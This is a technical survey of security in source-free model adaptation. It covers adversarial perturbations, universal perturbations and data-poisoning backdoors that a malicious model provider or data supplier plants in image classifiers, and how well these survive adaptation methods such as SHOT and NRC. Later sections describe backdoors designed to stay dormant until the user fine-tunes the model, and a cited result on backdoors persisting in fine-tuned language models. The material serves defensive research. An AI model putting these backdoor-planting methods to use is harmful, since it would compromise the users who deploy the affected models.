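# Security of model adaptation: source-side attacks, adversarial robustness and class-imbalanced target data

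## What model adaptation is, who can attack it and how safety is measured

Model adaptation means taking a classifier that someone else has trained and fitting it to new, unlabelled data without access to the original training data. Researchers also call it source-free domain adaptation. The source domain is the data the model first learned from, and the target domain is the differently distributed data it now has to classify. The source provider trains the model and hands it over. The user has the model's weights and a collection of unlabelled images, and has to make a better classifier from these. Both domains normally share the same classes. Nearly all the security research so far concerns image classifiers.

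Adaptation is needed because a classifier is trained on the assumption that later images will come from the same distribution as its training images. Often they do not, for example because a different camera took them or because they are drawings instead of photographs. This mismatch is called domain shift, and it can reduce accuracy severely. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, trained a network on computer-generated pictures of twelve kinds of object and tested it on real photographs of the same twelve. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes, rose from 46.6% to 82.9% after it was adapted to the unlabelled photographs.

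Labelling a fresh set of target images would also help, but it is expensive and would have to be repeated for every new setting. Older methods of domain adaptation avoid the labelling by aligning source and target data statistically during training, so they need both datasets in one place. *Model Adaptation* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) gives two reasons why that often fails. Many companies will release a trained model but not the customer data behind it, and collections of video or high-resolution images can be too large to move around. In the largest experiment by Liang and colleagues, the compressed source images take up 7,885 MB, about 46 times as much as the 173 MB trained model.

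Withholding the training data protects the people in it and saves bandwidth, but it also means that nobody outside the provider can inspect how the user's network was trained. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2023) observe in *AdaptGuard* that adaptation methods trust the provider unconditionally. SHOT and NRC, the two methods used in most of the security studies, illustrate the extent of this trust.

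### How SHOT and NRC adapt a model

SHOT (Source HypOthesis Transfer), a method by Liang and colleagues, treats the network as two parts. An encoder $g$ turns an image into a feature vector, and a classifier $h$ turns that vector into $K$ scores, one per class. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, where $p_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ given image $x$.

The provider trains the encoder and classifier on labelled source data with label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of each label's weight evenly across all classes. Features of the same class then tend to form tight, well-separated clusters. The user starts from a copy of this network, freezes the classifier and trains only the encoder. The classifier is frozen because, without the source data, it is the only remaining record of where each class lay in feature space. Adaptation therefore means moving the target images'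 features to where the frozen classifier can classify them correctly.

Without labels, the user needs some other sign that the features are moving the right way. Liang and colleagues ask what the outputs would look like if the domain gap had closed. The model would be sure about each image, and different images would land in different classes. The sureness enters as an entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ent} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

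This is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class and reaches $\log K$ when it spreads probability evenly. Minimising it alone has an easy and useless solution, which is to assign every image to the same class with full confidence. A diversity loss blocks that route by pushing the average prediction $\hat p$ over the whole target set towards uniform:

$$\mathcal{L}_{div} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k\log \hat p_k = D_{KL}\!\left(\hat p\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\right)-\log K, \qquad \hat p_k=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,p_k(x)\,]$$

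$\mathcal{L}_{div}$ is 0 when the model assigns every image to one class and falls to $-\log K$, or about $-4.2$ with 65 classes, when it spreads the images evenly across all $K$ classes.

These two losses can still make the model confidently wrong. Take an image of the second class with the output (0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Lowering its entropy will tend to push it into the first class. SHOT therefore adds pseudo-labels, class labels that the model itself assigns to unlabelled images, and it derives them from the shape of the target data instead of from single outputs. For each class it computes a centroid, the average feature vector of all target images weighted by how strongly each one points to that class, and then gives every image the label of the nearest centroid by cosine distance:

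$$c_k=\frac{\sum_{x} p_k(x)\,g(x)}{\sum_{x} p_k(x)}, \qquad \hat y(x)=\arg\min_k D_{\cos}\big(g(x),c_k\big)$$

It then recomputes each centroid as the plain mean of the images that now carry its label, and assigns the labels once more. Further rounds bring little. The full objective adds a cross-entropy term on these labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ent}+\mathcal{L}_{div}-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\log p_{\hat y(x)}(x)$$

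with $\beta = 0.3$ on the object datasets. SHOT refreshes the pseudo-labels at every pass through the data, for at most 15 passes. Liang and colleagues also ran the method with parts missing, on three benchmarks described further down.

| Accuracy (%) | Office | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, no adaptation | 79.3 | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Entropy loss only | 83.5 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
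| Entropy and diversity | 87.3 | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Entropy, diversity and clustered pseudo-labels | 88.6 | 71.8 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, the entropy term alone leaves the model almost 5 points worse than no adaptation. Adding the diversity term turns that loss into a gain of 10 points, and pseudo-labels add another point or two. Much of the improvement therefore comes from a term that relies on an assumption about the class mix, and this term does harm when the target classes are uneven.

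SHOT also keeps much of the provider's model. The encoder starts from the provider's weights, the last layer never changes, and the pseudo-labels come from features computed by the same network. It uses no outside evidence that could contradict the inherited model.

Neighborhood Reciprocity Clustering (NRC) uses each target image's nearest neighbours, whereas SHOT uses one centroid per class. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, noticed that target images of one class still cluster together in the source model's feature space even when the classifier no longer fits them. In one Office-Home task, about three-quarters of nearest neighbours had the correct label. NRC stores the features and predictions of all target images, looks up each image's nearest neighbours and trains the model to agree with their predictions.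 Mutual neighbours, where each image is among the other's nearest, get a weight of 1. Other neighbours, and neighbours of neighbours, get 0.1. A self-regularisation term keeps each image's prediction close to its current one, which limits the damage from a misleading neighbour, and a diversity loss again pulls the average prediction towards uniform. NRC averaged 72.2% on Office-Home against SHOT's 71.8%. The same group extended the method as NRC++ in *Trust your Good Friends* (2023), but the security studies attack and defend the 2021 version.

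### Three ways to make a classifier fail on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed by a small, computed perturbation so that the model misclassifies it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the idea precise by fixing a set $S$ of allowed perturbations in advance. For images this is usually every change that moves no pixel value by more than some $\varepsilon$. The attacker then looks inside $S$ for the perturbation that makes the model's loss $L$ on the true label $y$ as large as possible. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in small steps:

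$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed range around the original image if it falls outside. In the adaptation literature $\varepsilon$ is typically 4/255, so a colour value on the 0 to 255 scale can change by at most 4.

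PGD has become the standard test because it seems hard to beat with gradients alone. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the final losses were similar, and conjectured that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better. Their evidence is experimental, and they acknowledge that rare, much worse perturbations could exist, so accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on accuracy against the worst perturbation in $S$. The formula also uses the true label $y$, which an attacker may know but the user of an adapted model does not. Defences that train on adversarial examples during adaptation must use a pseudo-label instead.

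PGD computes a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it by two conditions on a vector $v$, where $\hat k(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to $x$:

$$\|v\|_p\le \xi, \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq \hat k(x)\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

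The first condition keeps the pattern faint. The second sets a minimum fooling rate by requiring the prediction to change on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. (In *AdaptGuard*, $\delta$ stands for that share itself.) The algorithm goes through a sample of images. For each image whose prediction has not yet changed, it finds the smallest extra perturbation that moves the image across a class boundary and adds it to $v$. If $v$ grows too large, the algorithm shrinks it back to the permitted size.

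For each of six networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a single pattern that could be added to any photograph, changing no pixel by more than 10 on the 255-point scale. The patterns altered between 78% and 94% of predictions on unseen photographs, depending on the network. The pattern computed on one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the predictions of each of the other five. This matters for adaptation because a provider can compute a pattern on the source model and keep it, and it may still work on whatever model the user later derives. The attacker does not need to query the victim's model for each image, as Sheng and colleagues point out in the AdaptGuard study.

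A backdoor is different in that someone plants it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, describe an attacker who picks a target label and a secret key, such as a particular pair of reading glasses in a face-recognition system. The model must give the target label to any input that shows the key and behave normally on everything else. In their experiments about 50 poisoned samples, in a training set of some 600,000, were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. One of their keys is a whole picture that the attacker mixes faintly into the image. This is the Blended attack, which the adaptation studies use again and again:

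$$x^{b}=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,I_{tri}$$

Here $I_{tri}$ is the trigger picture, often a Hello Kitty cartoon, and $\alpha$ is the mixing ratio. At $\alpha=0.1$, each pixel is nine-tenths original image and one-tenth trigger. The attacker gives these images the target label and trains as usual. Other backdoors in the same studies differ mainly in the trigger. BadNets uses a small patch of bright pixels, SIG adds a faint fixed signal to the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly.

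A provider who plants a backdoor tampers with training and leaves traces in the weights that a defender can look for. A universal perturbation exploits weaknesses that ordinary training leaves behind. The AdaptGuard experiments used the same honestly trained source models for the universal perturbation attack and the clean baseline, so checking those models for tampering would find nothing.

### Who controls what

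At the 2023 computer-vision conference ICCV, Ahmed, Al Arafat and colleagues, in *SSDA*, set out what a malicious provider and the user can each reach:

| | Source provider (attacker) | User (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Source training | yes | no |
| Source model | yes | yes |
| Source data | yes | no |
| Source labels | yes | no |
| Target training | no | yes |
| Target model | no | yes |
| Target data | no | yes |
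| Target labels | no | no |

The only row the two columns share is the source model, so an attack has to pass through it. After the handover, the provider knows neither the target images nor how the user will adapt the model to them. The user lacks the data that most backdoor defences need. Of the four existing defences that Ahmed and colleagues consider, three need either source data or labelled target data. The fourth, a pruning method called CLP, needs neither, but in their test on one Office-Home task it cut accuracy on untouched images from 74.2% to 56.5%. The user does control the target training, so a defence for this setting has to work during that training or directly on the weights. Research still considers this scenario. *REFINE* (2025), on backdoor defence in general, also starts from a pre-trained model in which an adversary may have planted a backdoor by any means.

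The table covers only one kind of attacker, but someone who supplies the target data can attack too. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a supplier who cannot change the source model and does not know which adaptation method the user will choose. The supplier controls the unlabelled images, in the hardest case only those of a single class. Since there are no labels to falsify, the supplier plants a backdoor by putting the trigger on images that truly belong to the target class and relying on the adaptation method to give them the matching pseudo-label. The supplier can find those images using the true labels or, if these are unavailable, guesses from CLIP, a freely available model that matches images to text.

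An attacker can also wait until the adapted model is in use and then perturb its inputs, even if the provider is honest and the data are clean. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation without Source Data* (Agarwal, Paudel and colleagues, 2021) studies this case with PGD. The attacker needs gradients from the adapted model or a similar network. A dishonest provider has an advantage because the source model closely resembles the one the user deploys. Sheng and colleagues tried this attack in the AdaptGuard study, computing a separate perturbation for each image on the source model and applying it to the adapted one.

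An uneven class mix needs no attacker. In the usual definition, as *Rethinking the Backbone in Class Imbalanced Federated Source Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) restates it, with $p$ for the source distribution and $q$ for the target,

$$p(x)\neq q(x),\quad p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x),\quad p(y)\neq q(y),\quad p(x\mid y)\neq q(x\mid y)$$

The images look different and the classes appear in different proportions, but the correct label for any given image stays the same. The difference in proportions is called label shift.

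Sheng and colleagues introduced poisoned target data in 2024 as their own addition to research on the security of model adaptation. Their list of earlier work in this area includes Agarwal's work, the two studies of malicious providers and, without explanation, ISFDA, a 2021 method for class-imbalanced adaptation. Class imbalance involves no adversary, so it is strictly a matter of reliability, but there are practical reasons to include it under security. Because the user has no labels, a model that has stopped recognising a rare class appears to work normally, as does one with a backdoor. The two problems can also be hard to tell apart, since both can cause too many images to be assigned to one class. Several defences against deliberate attacks rely on pseudo-labels, which class imbalance can corrupt even without an attacker.

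According to *Imbalance-Agnostic Source-Free Domain Adaptation via Avatar Prototype Alignment* (2023), ISFDA, a method for handling class imbalance, assumes that the source model can be trained with class-balanced sampling, but in practice the model is already trained when the user receives it. A method that depends on the provider's cooperation is also of little use to someone who has reason to distrust the provider.

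### The benchmarks

Most of the results come from five collections of labelled images. Each collection contains several domains with the same classes. In a task such as Art→Clipart, the model is trained on Art and adapted to Clipart.

- **Office**, also called Office-31, has 31 classes of office objects in three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam images and images from a DSLR camera. Li and colleagues count 2,817, 795 and 498 images in them, or 4,110 in all, while other papers give a total of 4,652.
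- **Office-Home** has about 15,500 images of 65 everyday objects in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs.
- **DomainNet126** is a 126-class subset of the larger DomainNet, with clip art, paintings, real images and sketches, and it comes with separate test images.
- **PACS** has 9,991 images in only seven classes, across four visual styles that include photographs and sketches.
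- **VisDA-C** has 12 classes, with 152,000 rendered images of 3D models as the source and 55,000 real photographs as the target.

Dataset size affects security tests as well as accuracy. The DSLR domain averages 16 images per class, and Sheng and colleagues dropped it as a target in their poisoning study because a single class had too few images to poison. The networks are mostly ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, designs from 2016, so the figures describe mid-sized image classifiers.

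### Accuracy, attack success rate and their pitfalls

Clean accuracy is the share of correct predictions on untouched images. Attacked accuracy is the same share after the attacker has added a perturbation or a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR), used for backdoors, is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Researchers can compute all three to compare methods in the laboratory, because they have labelled benchmarks and planted the trigger themselves. A user who has just received a model has neither the labels nor the trigger, and so cannot compute them.

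The ASR is the most popular of the three for backdoors and the easiest to misread. Take 1,000 triggered images, none of which truly belongs to the target class, and two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the target class | 900 | 50 |
| Classified correctly | 50 | 150 |
| Sent to some other wrong class | 50 | 800 |
| ASR | 90% | 5% |
| Attacked accuracy | 5% | 15% |

Model B gets 85% of the triggered images wrong, so it is useless whenever the trigger appears. Judged by ASR alone, it would look repaired. The attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer the model gives, but can still make it fail at will.

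This happened when Sheng and colleagues tracked both measures while adapting a backdoored model. The ASR dropped rapidly at the very start, which they attribute to the model reassigning images from the target class to other wrong classes. They argue for reporting accuracy alongside ASR, and the AdaptGuard results use clean and attacked accuracy throughout. Attacked accuracy alone does not show whether the errors serve the attacker. If every misclassified image is labelled "authorised employee", even a modest error rate is a serious security failure. A backdoor test therefore needs both ASR and attacked accuracy, plus clean accuracy to show how much the defence harms performance on clean inputs.

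Even a clean, perfectly accurate model has an ASR above zero if researchers put the trigger on every test image, including those that belong to the target class. The model correctly assigns those images to the target class, and each one counts as a successful attack. This floor equals the target class's share of the test images. If all classes are equally common, it is about 1.5% with 65 classes, 3.2% with the 31 classes of Office, 8.3% with the 12 of VisDA-C and 14.3% with the seven of PACS.

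Ahmed and colleagues define the ASR over test samples with embedded triggers and do not mention excluding any. Their lowest rates after defence, near 1.6% on Office-Home and 3% on Office, are about what a model without a backdoor would produce, so the backdoor has probably stopped working entirely in those cases. Sheng and colleagues report rates as low as 0.1% on Office-Home in the 2024 poisoning study, which is hard to explain unless they excluded the target class. A defence with a rate of 1.6% in the first paper may therefore be as good as one with 0.1% in the second.

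The fooling rate of a universal perturbation is the share of predictions it changes, whether or not they were correct. If a model classifies 600 of 1,000 images correctly and a perturbation changes 400 predictions, accuracy falls to 20% when all 400 were correct but cannot fall when all 400 were wrong. The fooling rate is therefore a poor measure of damage to a source model that already performs poorly on the target domain, and attacked accuracy is a better one.

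Average accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. SHOT averages 82.9% on VisDA-C, but its accuracy ranges from 94.9% for knives to 57.3% for cars, and the figure for cars was 67.6% before adaptation. The studies also differ in which images they score. SHOT is meant to label the same images it adapts to, whereas Agarwal and colleagues and the 2024 poisoning study each hold back a fifth of the target images for testing. That difference alone can produce a gap of a percentage point or two between papers.

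## Testing whether an attack prepared on the source model survives adaptation

A source-side attack matters only if it still works on the adapted model. Adaptation retrains the encoder on images the provider has never seen, which might well weaken the attack. Researchers test this by preparing the attack on the source model as a dishonest provider would, then adapting that model as an unsuspecting user would.

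### The procedure

1. Train the source model, either on partly poisoned images to plant a backdoor or honestly. In the honest case, compute a universal perturbation afterwards from the finished model and the source images.
2. Add the pattern or trigger to target images and run the unadapted source model on them. This shows how well the attack crosses the domain gap by itself.
3. Adapt the model to clean, unlabelled target images with the adaptation method's published settings.
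4. Run the adapted model on untouched target images and again on the same images with the pattern or trigger from step 1. Record clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and, for a backdoor, the ASR.
5. Repeat the backdoor test with an honestly trained source model. A trigger covers or distorts part of the image and causes some errors even when nobody has planted anything.

Because the usual ASR also counts images that truly belong to the attacker's class $t$, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, add a stricter flip rate. With $\delta$ as the trigger:

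$$\mathrm{ASR}_{flip}=\frac{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t,\ f(x_i)\neq t,\ f(x_i+\delta)=t\}}{\#\{i:\ y_i\neq t\}}$$

An image now counts only if it belongs to another class and the trigger moves it to $t$. With few classes, the two rates can differ widely. On tissue images with two classes, tumour and no tumour, an older attack had an ASR of 57.0% but a flip rate of only 1.9%, so it had in effect failed.

Attacks that use one pattern for every image are convenient for a provider, who can prepare them before the handover and never has to query the adapted model. Anyone who has the pattern can add it to an image years later without running a network.

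An attack tailored to each image does more damage. When Sheng and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD on the source model, with a perturbation bound of only 4/255, accuracy on Office-Home fell to 13.7% for SHOT and 5.5% for NRC. This attack does not query the adapted model either, but the attacker has to keep the source model and compute gradients for every image, which is difficult when someone else captures the images.

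### What survived SHOT and NRC

For their main tests, Sheng and colleagues used two universal perturbations and two backdoors. The perturbations change no colour value by more than 10/255. One comes from UAP, the iterative algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the other from GAP, which trains a generator network to produce the pattern. The backdoors are Blended and SIG, with 10% of the source images poisoned. The original SIG attack leaves the labels of poisoned images correct. Sheng and colleagues used a cruder version, taking images from all classes and relabelling them, because the adaptation datasets are small.

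The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50. The clean column shows source models trained without a backdoor. The backdoored models' clean accuracy is within two points of theirs, so comparing clean accuracy would not reveal the backdoor to a user.

| Accuracy (%) | Clean | UAP | GAP | Blended | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, source model | 59.4 | 17.9 | 22.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Office-Home, SHOT | 71.9 | 44.9 | 40.5 | 30.6 | 32.3 |
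| Office-Home, NRC | 71.8 | 38.8 | 37.6 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Office, source model | 79.1 | 42.4 | 34.2 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Office, SHOT | 88.8 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| Office, NRC | 88.1 | 61.9 | 53.2 | 11.8 | 23.8 |
| DomainNet126, source model | 56.5 | 33.9 | 25.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| DomainNet126, SHOT | 66.8 | 57.4 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 55.1 |
| DomainNet126, NRC | 69.6 | 57.1 | 45.0 | 40.9 | 45.8 |

All four attacks survived adaptation on average, but it weakened each of them. On Office-Home, UAP lowers the source model's accuracy by 41.5 points and the SHOT-adapted model's by 27.0. Under Blended, the source model classifies 1.4% of triggered images correctly. This is about the share of one class among 65, which suggests that the model assigns nearly every triggered image to the target class. SHOT raises accuracy on triggered images to 30.6%, compared with 71.1% for the adapted model on clean images.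 Adaptation therefore recovers some of the lost accuracy without any security measure, but the trigger still removes more than half of the adapted model's accuracy.

The averages combine very different outcomes. On the Sketch→Clipart task of DomainNet126, UAP lowers the source model's accuracy by 19.4 points but the SHOT-adapted model's by only 1.9, so adaptation removes almost all of the attack's effect. On Amazon→DSLR, the SHOT-adapted model has an accuracy of 1.7% under Blended, and the user's model is about as compromised as the provider's.

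Ahmed and colleagues measured ASR instead, and used heavier poisoning: 20% of the source images on Office and Office-Home, and 40% on VisDA-C. Their clearest case is Real-world→Art with BadNets, where the ASR is 100% for the source model and 99.59% after SHOT, while the adapted model classifies 74.21% of clean images correctly. On the same task, the ASR after SHOT is 98.06% for Blended and 99.88% for WaNet. Across all twelve Office-Home tasks, the ASR after SHOT averages roughly 89% for BadNets, 79% for Blended and 94% for WaNet.

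They also varied the network and the attack on two tasks, Art→Clipart and Clipart→Art. BadNets never fell below 95% with VGG, DenseNet and Inception networks, whereas it fell to 74.23% on Art→Clipart with the ResNet-50 used in the main experiments. The main experiments therefore, if anything, understate the risk to the user. Two later attacks also survived. ISSBA, which generates a different invisible trigger for each image, kept 93% and 97% on the two tasks. BppAttack, which hides its trigger by slightly reducing the image's colour depth, kept 44% on one task and 99.9% on the other.

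Both studies found that backdoors tend to weaken more when Amazon is the target domain. Ahmed and colleagues report that BadNets keeps an ASR of at least 97% when the target is DSLR or Webcam, but its ASR falls to 68.5% and 38.6% on the two tasks that adapt to Amazon. Sheng and colleagues report that SHOT's accuracy under Blended recovers to between 36% and 39% on those two tasks, and to no more than 17% on the other four. One possible reason is that Amazon has nearly six times as many images as DSLR, so the same number of passes through the data updates the weights nearly six times as often. Another is that the source models do much worse on Amazon before adaptation, so adaptation has more to change.

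The size of the target set alone cannot explain whether a backdoor survives adaptation. VisDA-C has far more target images than Amazon, but Ahmed and colleagues found an ASR of 95.84% for BadNets there, though with twice as much poisoning. WaNet's ASR fell to 31.81% on the same data. A user with a large target set therefore cannot count on adaptation to remove the backdoor.

### Does SHOT resist backdoors better than NRC?

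Sheng and colleagues conclude that how well a backdoor survives depends on the adaptation method, even when the backdoored source model is the same. They suggest that training on pseudo-labels acts as fine-tuning, which is known to weaken backdoors, whereas NRC only uses the structure of the target data. In their table, the backdoor mostly survives better under NRC, except for Blended on DomainNet126.

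Ahmed and colleagues found the opposite order when they tested SHOT, NRC and two other methods, G-SFDA and AaD, against BadNets. G-SFDA and AaD come from the group behind NRC and also use neighbouring images.

| ASR after adaptation (%) | Art→Clipart | Clipart→Art |
|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 74.23 | 96.33 |
| G-SFDA | 97.16 | 99.55 |
| NRC | 60.69 | 83.93 |
| AaD | 78.95 | 67.70 |

The two studies could both be right because they measured different things. Suppose a model adapted with SHOT classifies 74% of triggered images as the target class and 15% correctly, while one adapted with NRC classifies 61% as the target class and 10% correctly. NRC then has both the lower ASR and the lower attacked accuracy, because more of the images are assigned to other wrong classes. Neither study reports both measures for both methods, so the published results don't show whether this happened.

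The choice of tasks also explains some of it. The comparison by Ahmed and colleagues covers only Art→Clipart and Clipart→Art, and on these tasks SHOT leads NRC by between 0.6 and 4.3 points in the accuracy figures of Sheng and colleagues. Most of SHOT's average lead comes from other tasks, such as Art→Product, where it reaches 43.4% under the Blended backdoor and NRC reaches 24.2%. On Clipart→Product, NRC is ahead under both backdoors.

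The attacks differ as well. Ahmed and colleagues compared the methods only under BadNets, a patch trigger, while Sheng and colleagues compared them only under Blended and SIG, two whole-image triggers. In an appendix, Sheng and colleagues also tested BadNets and WaNet, but only with SHOT. The ASR on Office-Home was 80.2% for BadNets and 48.3% for WaNet. The WaNet figure is about half the 94% average calculated from Ahmed and colleagues' results for the same attack, dataset and adaptation method. Poisoning 20% of the images instead of 10% may account for much of that gap. At 46 points on nominally the same test, the gap between the two studies is far bigger than the difference between SHOT and NRC in either of them.

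The proposed explanation looks weaker than the ranking. If reliance on neighbours left backdoors in place, G-SFDA, NRC and AaD should all do badly, but on Art→Clipart their results range from 61% to 97%. The tables also give single figures without error bars. A fair test would adapt one set of backdoored source models with both SHOT and NRC on all twelve tasks, using a patch trigger and a whole-image trigger, and report ASR and attacked accuracy together. Until someone runs it, there is little reason to prefer either method on security grounds.

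### Why a backdoor outlasts training on clean data

Adaptation minimises a loss over clean target images. This loss does not include the model's output on $T(x)$, the image $x$ with the trigger added, so no gradient directly pushes that output towards the correct answer. The model's response to the trigger can change only as a side effect of what it learns from clean images.

How much training on clean images changes a backdoor depends on how far clean and triggered images use the same parts of the network. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified the four internal channels of ImageNet classifiers that contribute most to the target class on triggered images, then measured their contribution on 20,000 clean images. These channels ranked at around the 20th percentile of all channels for the BadNets and Blended attacks, and at the 0.6th for WaNet.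 Clean images hardly use the channels that carry the backdoor, so training on clean images probably leaves those channels largely unchanged.

The same study shows that inherited weights are essential to this account. Lee and colleagues trained a fresh ResNet-18 to imitate a backdoored ResNet-50 on clean images. The ASR fell from 99.11% in the original to 0.11% in the copy for BadNets, and from 99.89% to 0.10% for Blended. A new network trained only on the old one's outputs for clean images has no chance to learn the trigger. SHOT and NRC start from the provider's weights, so they inherit the backdoor and would have to unlearn it. AdaptGuard, the defence proposed by Sheng and colleagues, builds on this difference.

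Lee and colleagues then designed a backdoor that a student can learn from clean data. They searched the training images for a pattern that many of them already share, either in a small corner patch or in the coarse, low-frequency part of the image. They gave the target label to the 3% to 5% of images that have the pattern, without changing any pixels. To attack, they copied the pattern into another image. Because the pattern also occurs in clean images, the fresh student learned the false association, and its ASR was over 96%. In a variation where the student trained on 50 ImageNet classes, the ASR was at least 94% when the target class was among them and 0% when it was not.

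Nobody seems to have tried this attack on SHOT or NRC. It would work against them only if the pattern also appeared in the target domain, which is plausible when the source and target are photographs from different cameras, and less so when one is photographs and the other is sketches.

A backdoor may not survive adaptation even when the trigger is absent from the adaptation data. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, fine-tuning on a small sample of clean, labelled images cut the attack success rate of BadNets to 0.7% and that of WaNet to zero, but left Blended at 99.9%. In the BadNets case, clean accuracy also fell from 76.5% to 52.5%, so fine-tuning may have removed the backdoor by damaging the model in general. SHOT, which improves clean accuracy, left most of the BadNets backdoor in place.

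Universal perturbations plant no behaviour in the source model for adaptation to unlearn. They can transfer even between separately trained networks, and an adapted encoder is more similar to its source model than two such networks are to each other. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes recent attacks of this kind on pre-trained encoders, where an adversarial example made on the encoder also fools the models built on it. Most of these attacks only have to change the output, which is easier than steering it to a chosen class.

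The laboratory figures for universal perturbations may also somewhat overstate the risk to the user, because the tests add the pattern directly to the pixels. On an unadapted ResNet-50, Lee and colleagues found that JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the success of a universal perturbation from 82.9% to 9.3%. Attackers face such compression when their images pass through a camera or an upload service.

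### Attacks built to wake up after fine-tuning

No later study appears to have repeated the 2023 tests of SHOT and NRC with newer source-side attacks. The newest tests of whether a backdoor survives use ordinary fine-tuning, where the user has labels. They are still relevant because attackers now design the backdoor to survive the user's training.

The attack by Jin and colleagues leaves a backdoor dormant in the released encoder and relies on the user's own clean training to activate it. The attacker needs surrogate data, a small labelled dataset for the same kind of task as the user's, and works in three stages:

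- The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on the surrogate data, to imitate what users will do, and optimises a trigger that has no effect on the original encoder but sends images to the target class in the fine-tuned copies.
- The attacker trains the encoder on the ordinary task and on triggered images together, with penalties that keep it close to the original.
- The attacker trains it once more to suppress the backdoor. The loss requires some other class to outscore the target class by a fixed margin whenever the trigger is present. Then the attacker publishes the model.

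Earlier attacks of this type depended on the user freezing part of the encoder or choosing a task close to the original one. One of them, Latent Backdoor, drops from 99% to 0% when the user tunes all layers. The new attack survives full fine-tuning. In one experiment, the attacker prepared a ResNet-50 with one collection of aerial images and the user fine-tuned it on another, with "parking lot" as the target class. The ASR was 94.1% and the flip rate was 87.5%, compared with a flip rate of 17.9% for the best earlier attack. Jin and colleagues attribute the new attack's success mainly to learning the ordinary task alongside the backdoor.

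Step 2 of the procedure above therefore cannot replace step 4. A source model that does not respond to the trigger before adaptation may respond to it afterwards, so a user who scans only the downloaded model could pass it as clean.

Whether the attack would work under SHOT or NRC is an open question. Without labels, the user trains on the source model's own predictions, and the attacker has trained that model to ignore the trigger. But the source and target classes are the same in model adaptation, so a provider knows the user's task exactly, and knowing the task is the attack's most demanding requirement.

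### Other suppliers to trust

Users who never adapt the weights face a similar problem. In visual prompt learning, the user downloads a large pre-trained network, the backbone, and leaves it frozen. The user trains only a prompt, for example a border of pixels around every input image, that gets the backbone to perform a new task. In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into the backbone. Their attacker alternates between learning a prompt as the victim would and poisoning the backbone with that prompt in place.

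With a ResNet-50 and the ten-class image set CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.66%. The same trigger on a clean backbone had an ASR of 12.44%, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, so the trigger does little by itself. The backdoor needs both the prompt and the trigger. When Yang and colleagues added the trigger to ImageNet images and ran the backbone without a prompt, the ASR was 0.10%, exactly the rate expected by chance with a thousand classes.

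The backdoored backbone was also much more accurate on the user's task, reaching 91.04% on clean CIFAR-10 images compared with 51.58% for the backbone without the backdoor, because the attacker had trained it on similar data. A user who compares downloads by accuracy would pick the backdoored one, unless its slightly lower ImageNet accuracy (72% instead of 76%) deterred them.

The attack does not depend on the exact prompt or dataset. On a ResNet-18, its ASR was 97.28% when the victim used a fixed patch instead of a border, and 97.64% when the attacker had prepared it with STL-10, a different set of everyday images. When the attacker prepared it with photographs of faces, the ASR was still 79%, but accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 11.5%, and no user would keep such a model. The attack also requires the victim to follow the provider's instructions on which of the backbone's classes stand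 for which of the new ones.

A backdoor predictably survives in a frozen network, since nothing in the network changes. For language models, *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports an ASR of 67% after full fine-tuning of a small model on unrelated programming and arithmetic tasks, and no drop in ASR when the user froze some of the parameters to protect the model's earlier skills. Measures that preserve what the provider taught a model can therefore preserve the backdoor too.

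Some adaptation methods now use a second outside model. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents DIFO++, which uses CLIP as a guide and alternates between two steps. The first step keeps CLIP's weights frozen and tunes its text prompts to maximize the mutual information between its predictions and the target model's. The second trains the target model with pseudo-labels that combine both models' predictions, concentrating on images between the class clusters. *Closing the Confusion Loop* (2026) also keeps most of CLIP frozen and tunes the text prompts.

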